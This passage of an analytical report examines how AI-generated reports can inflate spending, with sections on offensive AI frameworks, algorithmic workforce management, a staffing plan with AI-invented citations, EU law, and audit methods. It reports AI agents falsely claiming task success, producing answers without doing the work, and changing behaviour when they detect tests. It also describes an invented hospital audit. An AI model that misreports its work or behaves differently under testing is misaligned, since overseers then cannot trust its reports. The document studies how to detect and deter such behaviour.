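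This is better evidence than the ransomware paper, for several reasons. The NCSC identified the tools attackers were using, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs direct AI agents to break into a system, and their developers originally intended them for authorised security tests. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used in October to compromise the European Commission. The FBI had separately warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Organisations in several sectors had also reported incidents of their own. British officials had predicted more attacks throughout the autumn, when the available evidence did not yet show them, so the agency does not seem to have announced a rise at the first opportunity.

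Its announcement still leaves the size of the rise uncertain, since Martin's account contains no counts. The new tools are also noisy, which makes their attacks easy to detect. If attackers switched from quiet methods to noisy ones, defenders would notice more attacks even if the number stayed the same. That probably does not explain the whole increase, because the tools also make attacks faster and cheaper, but a chart of detected attacks could exaggerate the increase. If developers later make such tools stealthier, the chart could instead understate the growth in attacks.

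The NCSC also has a stake in the subject, because it is a government agency whose importance grows with the threat. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) called for urgent investment in resilience, but most of that investment would go to other organisations' basic security and not to the NCSC. The agency stressed that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Dave Chismon, one of its senior officials, had also warned that autonomous AI network defences were not yet mature enough to rely on, a warning that a body trying to sell such defences is unlikely to have given.

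The link between the warnings and higher spending is again mostly presumed. The budget surveys and news reports that link AI to higher security spending do not trace any purchase to a particular warning. The closest thing to a documented link is the case of the chief executive who told engineers to drop everything else. A series of incidents prompted that decision, which is how spending on a real threat should come about.

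The NCSC's warning would be a good reason for the invented hospital to spend more on installing updates and replacing exposed passwords, but a much weaker reason to extend the vendor's monitoring to the last 2,000 devices. The vendor could quote the warning accurately in its next report and still draw the wrong conclusion, because a growing threat does not show which defence is worth buying.

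## Case records from algorithmic management

Algorithmic management means using software to schedule, assign, monitor or evaluate workers. A manager who reads a report that staff are idle, or that next Tuesday will be quiet, may cut shifts or pay for closer monitoring. Either decision changes the data behind the next report. The case records are less complete than those on security. Court rulings, surveys and complaints show how the software affects workers, but they rarely show what a manager spent because of it.

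### How the software produces a forecast or a score

A scheduling program for a shop typically works in four steps:

1. It counts the sales in each half-hour of past weeks.
2. It forecasts the coming weeks from those counts, with adjustments for holidays and promotions.
3. It divides the forecast by the number of customers one employee can serve.
4. It fits the resulting shifts to employees' contracts, their availability and the wage budget.

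The manager sees a finished rota and its cost. The figure for how many customers an employee can serve may be years old or come from a different shop, but the manager can't tell that from the rota.

A productivity score usually combines several measures. CEC European Managers, which represents managers, describes platforms that rate workers on speed, response patterns, customer feedback and adherence to set standards. Suppose a delivery company gives up to 40 points for speed, 30 for customer ratings and 30 for accepting jobs, and flags anyone who scores below 80. A courier who gets 90 percent for speed, 80 percent for ratings and 60 percent for accepting jobs scores 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. If she had accepted two more jobs in every 20, she would have scored 81. Her manager sees the flagged score but may never learn that she turned those jobs down because the roads were icy.

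Real drivers describe the same pressure. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

### From idle time to more monitoring

Software that measures work can easily count unrecorded work as idleness. The Conversation's *3 ways ‘algorithmic management’ makes work more stressful and less satisfying* describes nurses who had to tag their care activities in an app. Their employer paid them only for tagged tasks.

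Suppose the invented hospital group gives its home-care nurses a similar app, and they tag an average of six hours per eight-hour shift. The software reports the other two hours, 25 percent of the shift, as idle and recommends location tracking, for which the vendor charges per nurse. So far the extra monitoring has corrected a mistake, because it shows that one of those hours was spent driving and cuts reported idle time by half.

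But the software now also records how long each visit lasts, and it starts to flag visits that take longer than the median. About half of visits will be longer than the median however fast the nurses work, so the software will always have slow visits to report. If managers respond to each report by buying more monitoring, the hospital has a reporting loop that meets all four conditions.

Managers might instead cut the number of nurses. The remaining nurses would hurry through untagged work, such as calming a frightened patient, and reported idle time would fall again. The cut would then seem to have removed only wasted time.

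### A forecast that turns customers away

A staffing forecast that is too low can seem accurate because the resulting short staffing prevents the sales that would have proved it wrong. Suppose a shop gets 40 customers an hour on half of its Tuesday afternoons and 60 an hour on the other half. Each assistant can serve 10 customers an hour, and the shop has always had six assistants, enough to serve everyone.

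The shop then buys scheduling software, which uses average past sales, 50 an hour, as its forecast and schedules five assistants. On busy Tuesdays, ten customers an hour now leave without buying anything. Average sales fall to 45 an hour, and the software uses that figure as its next forecast.

| Period | Forecast sales per hour | Assistants | Sales on quiet days | Sales on busy days | Average sales |
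|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | – | 6 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| First | 50 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Second | 45 | 4.5 | 40 | 45 | 42.5 |
| Third | 42.5 | 4.25 | 40 | 42.5 | 41.25 |
| Eventually | 40 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

(Half an assistant is someone who works half the afternoon.)

The shop has lost a fifth of its sales, but a manager who compared the forecasts with the sales would think the software was accurate, if a little optimistic, and getting better. If each sale earns $8 before wages and an assistant costs $20 an hour, the shop saves $40 an hour in wages but loses $80 an hour in earnings from sales.

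The forecasts follow the same equation as the runaway budgets, with *n* = 20 and *k* = 0.5, but here the loop shrinks the quantity being measured. Hardt's ratio test would reveal the feedback, but only because demand in this example is perfectly steady. In a real shop, a counter on the door would be more useful because it would show 60 people coming in and only 40 buying. It would still miss customers who had stopped coming because of the queues.

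Strictly, this is a feedback loop but not yet a reporting loop, because the wages the shop saves do not pay for the software. They would if the vendor's fee were a share of the savings. A vendor that charged per scheduled employee would lose money as the forecast fell, so it would have some reason to fix the forecast.

Scores can shrink a worker's record in much the same way. Simet and Bacciarelli recount a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider who gets fewer shifts has fewer chances to show she is reliable, so one illness could affect her score for a long time.

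A field experiment at the clothing chain Gap supports the assumption that sales depend on the schedule. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned some of 28 stores to adopt steadier scheduling, with measures such as more consistent shift times and extra staff in selected stores. Sales rose by about 3 percent and hours of labour fell by about 2 percent, so sales per hour rose by about 5 percent.

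This test was of scheduling practices, so it does not show whether software schedules better or worse than a manager. The stores adopted several changes together, so the result does not show how much the extra staff contributed. But if a better schedule raises sales, past sales partly reflect past schedules, and software that learns from them will treat sales lost to bad scheduling as low demand.

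### What managers and workers report

Most of the evidence that employers benefit comes from asking managers. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, analysed a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises how many of their firms had at least one tool of each kind:

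| | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that only collects data about workers, and the tools don't have to use AI, so a firm with an electronic time clock could count as an adopter.

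More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools on the survey's list. A reporting loop could produce this pattern, since each tool's reports can help justify buying the next, but firms could also have bought the tools as a package from one vendor. The survey did not record why firms bought the tools or in what order.

Milanez and colleagues found that 60 percent of managers said the tools had improved their decisions. These managers credited better information, faster decisions and more freedom to decide for themselves. Managers also thought the tools had increased their job satisfaction. American managers commonly believed the tools had reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

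A manager's impression is weak evidence that a decision was right. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down. The manager of the shop with the shrinking forecast would probably have told the OECD that her decisions had improved.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28 percent), followed by not being able to follow the software's logic (27 percent) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27 percent). The first two would make a feedback loop harder to stop. For example, a manager who cannot see where a forecast came from has little basis for rejecting it. Nearly 90 percent said their firm had some safeguard, most often guidelines. The OECD notes that nobody has yet established which safeguards work.

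TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, read the same survey less favourably. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), it called the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate.

Studies of workers are also mostly critical. The Conversation reports on 45 studies, of which 41 found consistently negative effects on workers and four found mixed effects. Researchers may be more likely to study workplaces where people are already complaining, which could skew these results. The studies also do not establish whether employers gained, since a system can make work more stressful and still raise output.

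Complaints about wrongful suspensions are easier to check, because someone eventually reviews the decision. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the answers are accurate, roughly one worker in seven had lost access to work over something they had not done. A false deactivation can cost a driver days of income, whereas a false security alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Being right half the time is therefore less acceptable for deactivations than for security alerts, where it is very good. The platform bears little of the lost income, so it has less reason to reduce the errors.

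### The staffing plan with invented sources

A report can misdirect staff even if it doesn't lead to spending on the software that was used to help write it. In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a health workforce plan by the consulting firm Deloitte. The plan projected the need for 21 occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan*, 2025).

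That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four of the plan's citations were to papers that did not appear to exist. The province had paid nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for the plan. According to Canadian Accountant, Deloitte later admitted that the false citations came from the use of AI, but the firm told The Independent that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" (*Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*).

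Two of the false citations supported claims about what saves money. One was that recruitment and retention bonuses cost less than replacing staff who leave. The plan attributed this to a cost-effectiveness study of a programme to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, one of the supposed authors, said that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

The claim may still be true, depending on how many nurses would have stayed anyway. Suppose a hospital pays 100 nurses a bonus of $10,000 each, and 15 of them would otherwise have left. If the bonus persuades five of the 15 to stay, the hospital has spent $200,000 for each nurse it kept, which is probably more than a replacement would cost. If it persuades all 15, the figure is about $67,000. A real study could have helped the province tell which case was closer to the truth.

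The plan does not meet the conditions for a reporting loop. The AI tool gained nothing from the invented sources, Deloitte's fee did not depend on the plan's recommendations, and no later report drew on data the plan generated. No public evidence shows that the false citations changed how the province hired or paid anyone.

The contrast is less clear for Deloitte itself. The plan recommended generative AI to support clinical decisions, and suggested using AI to analyse hospital data and help decide how to allocate resources. Deloitte encourages its clients to adopt AI and helps them do so. In June 2025, a month after the plan came out, the province chose Deloitte to review its nurse staffing. Nothing shows that the plan won Deloitte this contract, but a consultant whose reports lead to further reports has the same conflict of interest as the hospital's vendor.

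### What the Platform Work Directive requires

European law now requires some employers to check what their management software does to workers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms. The main duties that bear on feedback loops are these:

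- **Evaluation.** At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions by its automated systems affect workers, and must involve their representatives.
- **Oversight.** The platform must employ enough people to oversee the systems, with the training and authority to override them. It may not dismiss or punish these people for doing so.
- **Correction.** If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or ceasing to use it.
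- **Human decisions.** Only a human being may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
- **Disclosure.** The platform must tell workers which main parameters its automated decisions use and how much weight each one has.

Disclosure would help the courier with the score of 78, because she would learn that accepting jobs counts for 30 points. Protecting people who override the system is also valuable, because a supervisor who expects to be blamed for every override will probably stop making them. The rule on human decisions could achieve less than intended if the human approves whatever the software suggests. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators had already fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

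The evaluation covers effects on workers, so it might not find a self-confirming forecast. A platform could comply fully while its software underestimated demand every week. The platform carries out the evaluation itself, although workers' representatives take part and receive the results. The directive does not cover an ordinary shop's rota software or the hospital's app for its own nurses. The separate EU AI Act applies only to tools that use AI.

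Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had written the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, and Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three of these countries, all but Lithuania. Haász also reported that about ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met some of the requirements.

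Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On 25 September, Germany's upper house of parliament had asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistleblower directive.

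Even in the four countries that were on time, platforms may not have to complete their first evaluations until December 2028. They must give the results to workers' representatives, and to workers and national authorities on request, but the directive does not require them to publish anything.

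## How to audit the loop

The Platform Work Directive's evaluations assess harm to workers, so an organisation that wants to know whether a system's reports are inflating its budget will have to arrange its own audit. The audit should test the report, the belief, the allocation and the operation separately, because a false report and an uncritical board need different remedies.

### Testing the report

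The simplest test is to take each claim that a log could contradict, such as "the system examined all 8,000 devices", and look it up. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, automated a check of this kind for 97 professional tasks that five AI models had each attempted:

1. A program reads the agent's last message and decides whether the agent claimed success.
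2. The program reruns the task's own grading code on the files the agent left behind.
3. If the rerun confirms that the work failed, a claim of success counts as false.

The rerun matters because recorded scores can be wrong too. Between two and nine of each model's recorded passes turned out to be failures. False claims of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although about half of Sonnet's were milder exaggerations.

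This check takes little work once the logs exist, because nobody has to run the agent again. Getting logs that the vendor cannot edit is harder, so a buyer should ask for them in the contract and store them on its own servers.

An auditor who checks logs can also miss invented results. Sediqin and colleagues built a second check for correct answers that the agent had never worked out, and tested it by inserting correct answers into runs that had passed. The check caught 36 of 38 insertions that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a script had written into the output. The same kind of check could miss a monitoring script that marked every device as "scanned" without scanning any.

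A log can show that a report was false, but not that the system judged it to be false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that loses track of a failed result because the surrounding software dropped it from the agent's history. The agent's report would then be wrong but honest. A dishonest report would also mislead the board, but the vendor would have to fix a different problem. The paper also warns against training a model on the reasoning records that testers use to catch it, because the model may learn to obscure its reasoning.

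One suggestion is to borrow mutation testing from software engineering. An auditor would give the system the same evidence several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the reader's job title or the last heading in the template. If the requested amount changes, something other than the evidence is influencing it. This costs little more than the tokens. The auditor should first repeat the unchanged version, because agents are inconsistent. In Sediqin and colleagues' tests, 18 to 46 percent of tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial and fail over five identical runs.

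None of these checks shows what the system overlooked. An auditor can estimate how much it missed by planting defects, as OverclaimBench did in its folders. Suppose an auditor plants 20 harmless imitation intrusions in the hospital's network and the system reports 12 of them. If real intrusions are about as hard to find, the 34 events it reported were about 60 percent of the total, and the true number was about 57. With only 20 imitations, the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 88.

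Planted defects also help distinguish a growing threat from a more sensitive detector. If confirmed events double while the system still finds 60 percent of the planted defects, more events are probably occurring on the network. If the system now finds nearly all of the planted defects, much of the increase comes from better detection.

The test mainly requires staff time and care to ensure that no real attacker can use what the auditor plants. It fails if the imitations are easier to find than real intrusions, or if the system identifies them as imitations. Some models change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test, and a vendor that learns what the imitations look like can tune its product to find them.

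### Testing the belief

A report can be accurate and still leave the principal with a false picture. To check for this, someone with no stake in the answer should measure the outcome that the spending is meant to improve, using data the system did not produce. That person should not run the department or work for a firm that sells the remedy. For a customer-service agent, the outcome could be the number of calls that still reach a human representative. For the hospital, it could be the hours that wards lose to computer failures caused by intrusions. This test is the most expensive so far, and it works badly when the outcome is rare, as serious intrusions are.

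Measuring how much the report changes the reader's estimates is much easier. Before opening it, the head of security writes down how many incidents she expects and how much she would spend, then does the same after reading it. This takes five minutes. The Nvidia experiment used the same procedure with share prices. If a dozen reports in a row all raise her estimates, either she keeps underestimating the problem or the reports are slanted, and the independent measurement can show which.

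An auditor would learn very little from a single report. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly argue that proving someone relied too heavily on an AI system usually requires looking at many decisions and having some knowledge of the right answers. They suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions. If a manager approved a 40-page request two minutes after it arrived, she probably didn't read it.

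Having a second AI system check the first would cost far less than hiring an independent analyst, but its judgements may be unreliable. Advani and colleagues, cited by Sediqin and colleagues, found that confident language sways AI judges when they try to spot false claims of success. The best judge scored no more than 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Laurito and colleagues (2025) reported that language models tend to favour text written by AI, which could give the first system's report an advantage over a sceptical analyst's memo. The second system may also share the first one's pro-AI bias.

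However, AI judges can do well with a narrower question and good evidence. Sediqin and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the results of the rerun and a digest of the log, and asked how serious each false claim was. Its answers closely matched those of human annotators. It did not seem to favor related models, since GPT-5.6 Sol received the most verdicts of reaching answers without doing the work, and human checks confirmed all 49 of them. The researchers used the model only to label evidence, by a majority of three votes, and applied fixed rules to reach the final verdict. An auditor could similarly use a second AI system to sort the evidence, while a person chooses the sample and makes the decision.

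### Testing the allocation

Even a well-informed board can keep paying out of habit. A stopping rule, written before the money is spent, specifies which result would end the spending, who will check for it, and when. For example, a rule might read, "Monitoring of the 4,000 new devices ends after a year unless a hand search shows that the monitoring found at least ten problems the antivirus software missed."

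The board should write the rule in advance because the rest of a project looks cheap once most of the money is spent, as with the $100,000 project that an agent requested in instalments. The rule should also set the number of checks, because otherwise a department can wait for a good quarter before asking for more money. A useless programme with a 5 percent chance of looking good in any one quarter has a 19 percent chance of looking good at least once in a year.

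Stopping rules are quick to write but easy to get wrong. If the rule depends on a count that the vendor produces, the vendor can meet it by lowering the threshold for an alert. If it depends on the number of serious intrusions, a year without any could mean that the monitoring worked or that nobody attacked. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, and someone outside the department should decide when to use it.

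Boards can also require each request for more money to include an equally detailed plan for spending a fifth less than now. The plan would list which devices would lose coverage and which of last year's findings the system would have missed on that budget. This exposes needs that appear in the report only because nobody asked how to spend less. Preparing the plan may take an analyst a few days. An AI system can argue fluently for either budget, so the list of missed findings is more useful than the argument. Departments sometimes protect their budgets by offering to cut whatever the board would miss most, so someone outside the department should choose the cut.

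A more drastic approach is to stop the report from affecting the allocation at all. Google gives its teams fixed amounts of internal credit to buy access to AI chips. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) works out how to set the prices in such a market. A team can state the most it wants of each kind of chip, but overstating doesn't help because its credits still limit what it can buy. A hospital could likewise fix the monitoring budget for a year and let the department decide which devices to cover. But somebody still has to set the credits, which Deng and colleagues take as given, and the problem returns if that person relies on the system's reports.

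### Testing the operation

The most direct way to test the loop is to vary the system's budget at random. Suppose the hospital group runs 20 clinics. For one quarter, it gives ten of them, chosen at random, $1,000 of processor time each and the other ten $2,000 each. The system then requests an average of $2,500 for each clinic in the first group and $3,100 for each in the second. An extra $1,000 of spending raised reported need by $600, so *k* in the budget model is 0.6.

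This avoids the weakness in Hardt's ratio test, in which a growing threat looks like feedback. If attackers become more active, requests should rise in both groups, and the difference between them will still show the budget's effect.

At the end of the quarter, analysts who do not know which clinics had the bigger budget search all 20 by hand for remaining problems. Combining the two measurements gives four possible results:

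| With a bigger budget, reported need | Problems that remain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fewer | The system finds real problems, and the extra requests may be justified |
| Rises | About the same | The spending is producing reported need without much benefit |
| Stays the same or falls | Fewer | The spending is meeting a real need |
| Stays the same or falls | About the same | The extra spending does little |

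The second row indicates a misleading loop. But "about the same" may only mean that the trial was too small, a problem that ruined many advertising trials. Repeating the trial for several quarters helps, but it leaves some clinics with less protection for longer. The groups can also affect each other. If the system finds an attack in one clinic and then checks the others for it, the clinics with smaller budgets will benefit too, and the trial will understate the effect of the extra spending. The vendor should not know which clinics are in which group, or it could take extra care over some of them.

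### How many reports to check

An organisation that cannot check every report can check some at random and penalise false ones. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for cases such as welfare benefits, where an agency can investigate only some applicants. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie.

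Suppose a false report gains a vendor 100 (in thousands of dollars) and the penalty for being caught is 400. If the hospital audits a share *p* of reports, and every audit catches a false one, then lying brings the vendor an average of

100 − 400*p*

more than honesty does. This is zero when *p* is one quarter, so honesty pays better only if the hospital checks more than one report in four. In general:

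audit rate > gain from misreporting / penalty

The audit rate has to be above the threshold of one in four. At exactly one in four, the vendor does equally well by lying, and Das and colleagues assume that it would then lie. In one of their examples, which has the same proportions, the principal's guaranteed payoff is 0.25 at the threshold and almost 1.875 just above it. If all the vendors face the same stakes, a programme that audits one report in five deters none of them.

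A larger penalty allows fewer audits. Doubling it to 800 would halve the required rate. Audits also work best on claims that someone could gain by falsifying. In Das and colleagues' example, auditing the lower claim is useless because nobody would falsely make it. A vendor paid per device has a reason to exaggerate, so the hospital should check its requests for expansion. If the vendor is on a flat fee, it gains more by doing little work and claiming that all is well, so the hospital should check its reassuring reports.

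Real audits are less reliable than those in the model. Suppose an audit catches a share *d* of false reports and wrongly condemns a share *f* of honest ones. The same reasoning then gives:

audit rate > gain / (penalty × (*d* − *f*))

With *d* at 80 percent and *f* at 10 percent, the hospital has to audit more than 36 percent of reports. If audits were as weak as the log check that caught 2 of 45 scripted answers, auditing every report would produce an average penalty of about 18, far below the gain of 100.

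The gain is also easy to underestimate. If a false report leads to a three-year extension worth 100 a year, the vendor gains 300. With the same imperfect audits and a penalty of 400, the required audit rate is above 100 percent, so even auditing every report would not be enough and the hospital would need a larger penalty.

The formula suits a benefits agency with thousands of applicants better than a hospital that receives four reports a year. If the hospital audited each report with a probability of one quarter, it would audit none of them in about 32 percent of years. It would do better to check a random sample of the claims in every report.

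### Who should pay the penalty

An AI system has no money or contract to lose, so it is not obvious what would count as a penalty for it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, describing a penalty in the prompt reduced exaggeration but did not eliminate it. During training, a developer can give false reports a lower reward, but this helps only if the grader checks the work itself and not just how the report reads.

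The vendor is a better target for penalties because it can lose money and it controls the instructions, the report template and the alert threshold. Even if it builds its product on another company's model, it can choose a different model or have a person check the reports. The contract could require the vendor to provide a refund and a fixed payment for each claim that the logs show to be false, whether or not anyone intended to mislead, so the hospital would not have to prove what the system "believed".

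The penalty should apply to statements about work done, such as the number of devices examined, not to honest judgements about how serious a threat is. A vendor that had to pay for every false alarm might keep quiet about a real intrusion. The vendor could also avoid penalties by writing vaguely, since nobody can disprove "enhanced visibility across the environment", so the contract should list the figures every report must contain. The vendor will probably charge more for accepting the risk.

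Penalizing the vendor doesn't stop the hospital's own staff from changing the report. The head of security could remove the caveats before the report reaches the board, so the auditor should compare the version the vendor sent with the one the board read.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law mentions both feedback loops and excessive trust in AI, but it would not cover most reporting loops. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such loop with "appropriate mitigation measures".

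The clause covers only systems that keep learning, but a reporting loop can form even when the system doesn't. Even if the hospital's vendor never retrained its system, the board's spending would still change which devices the system has data on, and so what it reports next.

The system must also be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as managing workers, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan, and serving as a safety component in critical infrastructure or medical products. A network monitoring system probably does not qualify unless its intended purpose is to protect health, safety or property. The provider determines that purpose, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. If it used AI, the invented app that tracks home-care nurses would be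 more likely to qualify.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The article emphasizes systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as a budget report does.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify several weaknesses in the clause. It requires awareness of over-reliance but not a reduction in it, so a provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. It names only providers, although the buyer controls the workload, training and working conditions that help cause over-reliance. They argue that buyers plausibly have a similar duty under another article, and that courts should ask whether the measures work. Too many warnings could also make people dismiss correct outputs. A reporting loop has another gap, because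 the people assigned to oversee the system may be analysts, while the board members who approve the spending see only a summary.

Neither article applies yet. The amending regulation sets these dates:

| System | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
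| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells a scheduling tool to private companies in 2026 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to comply. Late technical standards were one reason for the current dates. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

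Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This less prominent requirement may be more useful to auditors, who can compare the stated accuracy with the share of planted defects that the system finds.

### Auditing the hospital's monitoring system

The invented hospital group must now decide whether to follow the system's second report and cover its last 2,000 devices. Suppose the board asks an internal auditor, who does not report to the head of security, to examine the request. The auditor's findings are also invented.

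**Is there a loop?** The board's minutes cite the first report as the reason for the extra $300,000 a year. Most of that money went to the vendor, the spending doubled the number of watched devices, and the board will soon use the second report to decide whether to spend more. All four conditions for a loop hold, which justifies the cost of checking.

**Is the report accurate?** According to the logs, the system received data from 8,000 devices but analysed only 7,200. Counting only the analysed devices raises the rate of confirmed events from 4.25 to 4.7 per thousand, still slightly below the first quarter's 5. The original 4,000 devices, which the system analysed fully in both quarters, had 20 confirmed events and then 19. The threat does not seem to have grown, but the counts are so small that it could have risen by half without the auditor being able to tell.

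The auditor then plants 40 imitation intrusions, and the system finds 30. If it finds real intrusions at the same rate, the 34 confirmed events were three-quarters of the total, and the system missed about 11 more (plausibly 6 to 23). Covering the last 2,000 devices would add seven or eight confirmed events a quarter, if they produce events at the same rate as the devices added most recently. So the hospital might gain more by getting the vendor to improve detection on the devices it is already paid to monitor.

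Finally, the vendor reruns the report 20 times on the same data, ten times with the heading "Recommended expansion" in the template and ten times without it. All ten reports with the heading recommend full coverage, compared with four of the ten without it.

**Did the board draw the right conclusion?** The head of security had expected four or five real incidents in the first quarter, and the report listed 20. A security specialist from another hospital group, who has nothing to sell, reviews the 20 and finds that four could have given an intruder access to patient records. The others were problems such as outdated software, which needed fixing but were not the kind of incident she had estimated. Her estimate had been about right, but the report had led her to count these other problems as incidents too. The specialist also finds that ordinary antivirus software would have caught 25 of the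 34 events in the second quarter.

**Is the money well spent?** The previous expansion cost $300,000 a year for 4,000 devices, so 2,000 more might cost $150,000. They would yield about 30 confirmed events a year, and the antivirus software would miss about eight of them. The hospital would pay roughly $19,000 for each event it would not otherwise have caught. A finance analyst writes the case for spending less, which is to return to 4,000 devices. This would save $300,000 a year and lose about 16 such events, again about $19,000 each. If the board thinks $19,000 per event is too much for 2,000 more devices, it should also reconsider the previous expansion.

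**Does spending create reported need?** The auditor runs the trial in the 20 clinics and, as described earlier, requests rise by $600 for every extra $1,000. The hand search finds 10 remaining problems in the clinics with the bigger budget and 11 in the others. This looks like the second row of the table, but the numbers are too small to rule out a useful benefit.

The auditor recommends against covering the last 2,000 devices for now. The vendor should analyse the 800 neglected devices or refund a tenth of its fee, and remove the heading from its template. The board should spend part of the $150,000 on installing software updates faster, which would help against most attackers whether or not the monitoring detects them.

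The auditor also proposes that analysts search a random 500 of the unwatched devices by hand every quarter. They would expect to find about three problems. If they found six or more, the board would reconsider the expansion at its next meeting, whatever the system's own report recommends.
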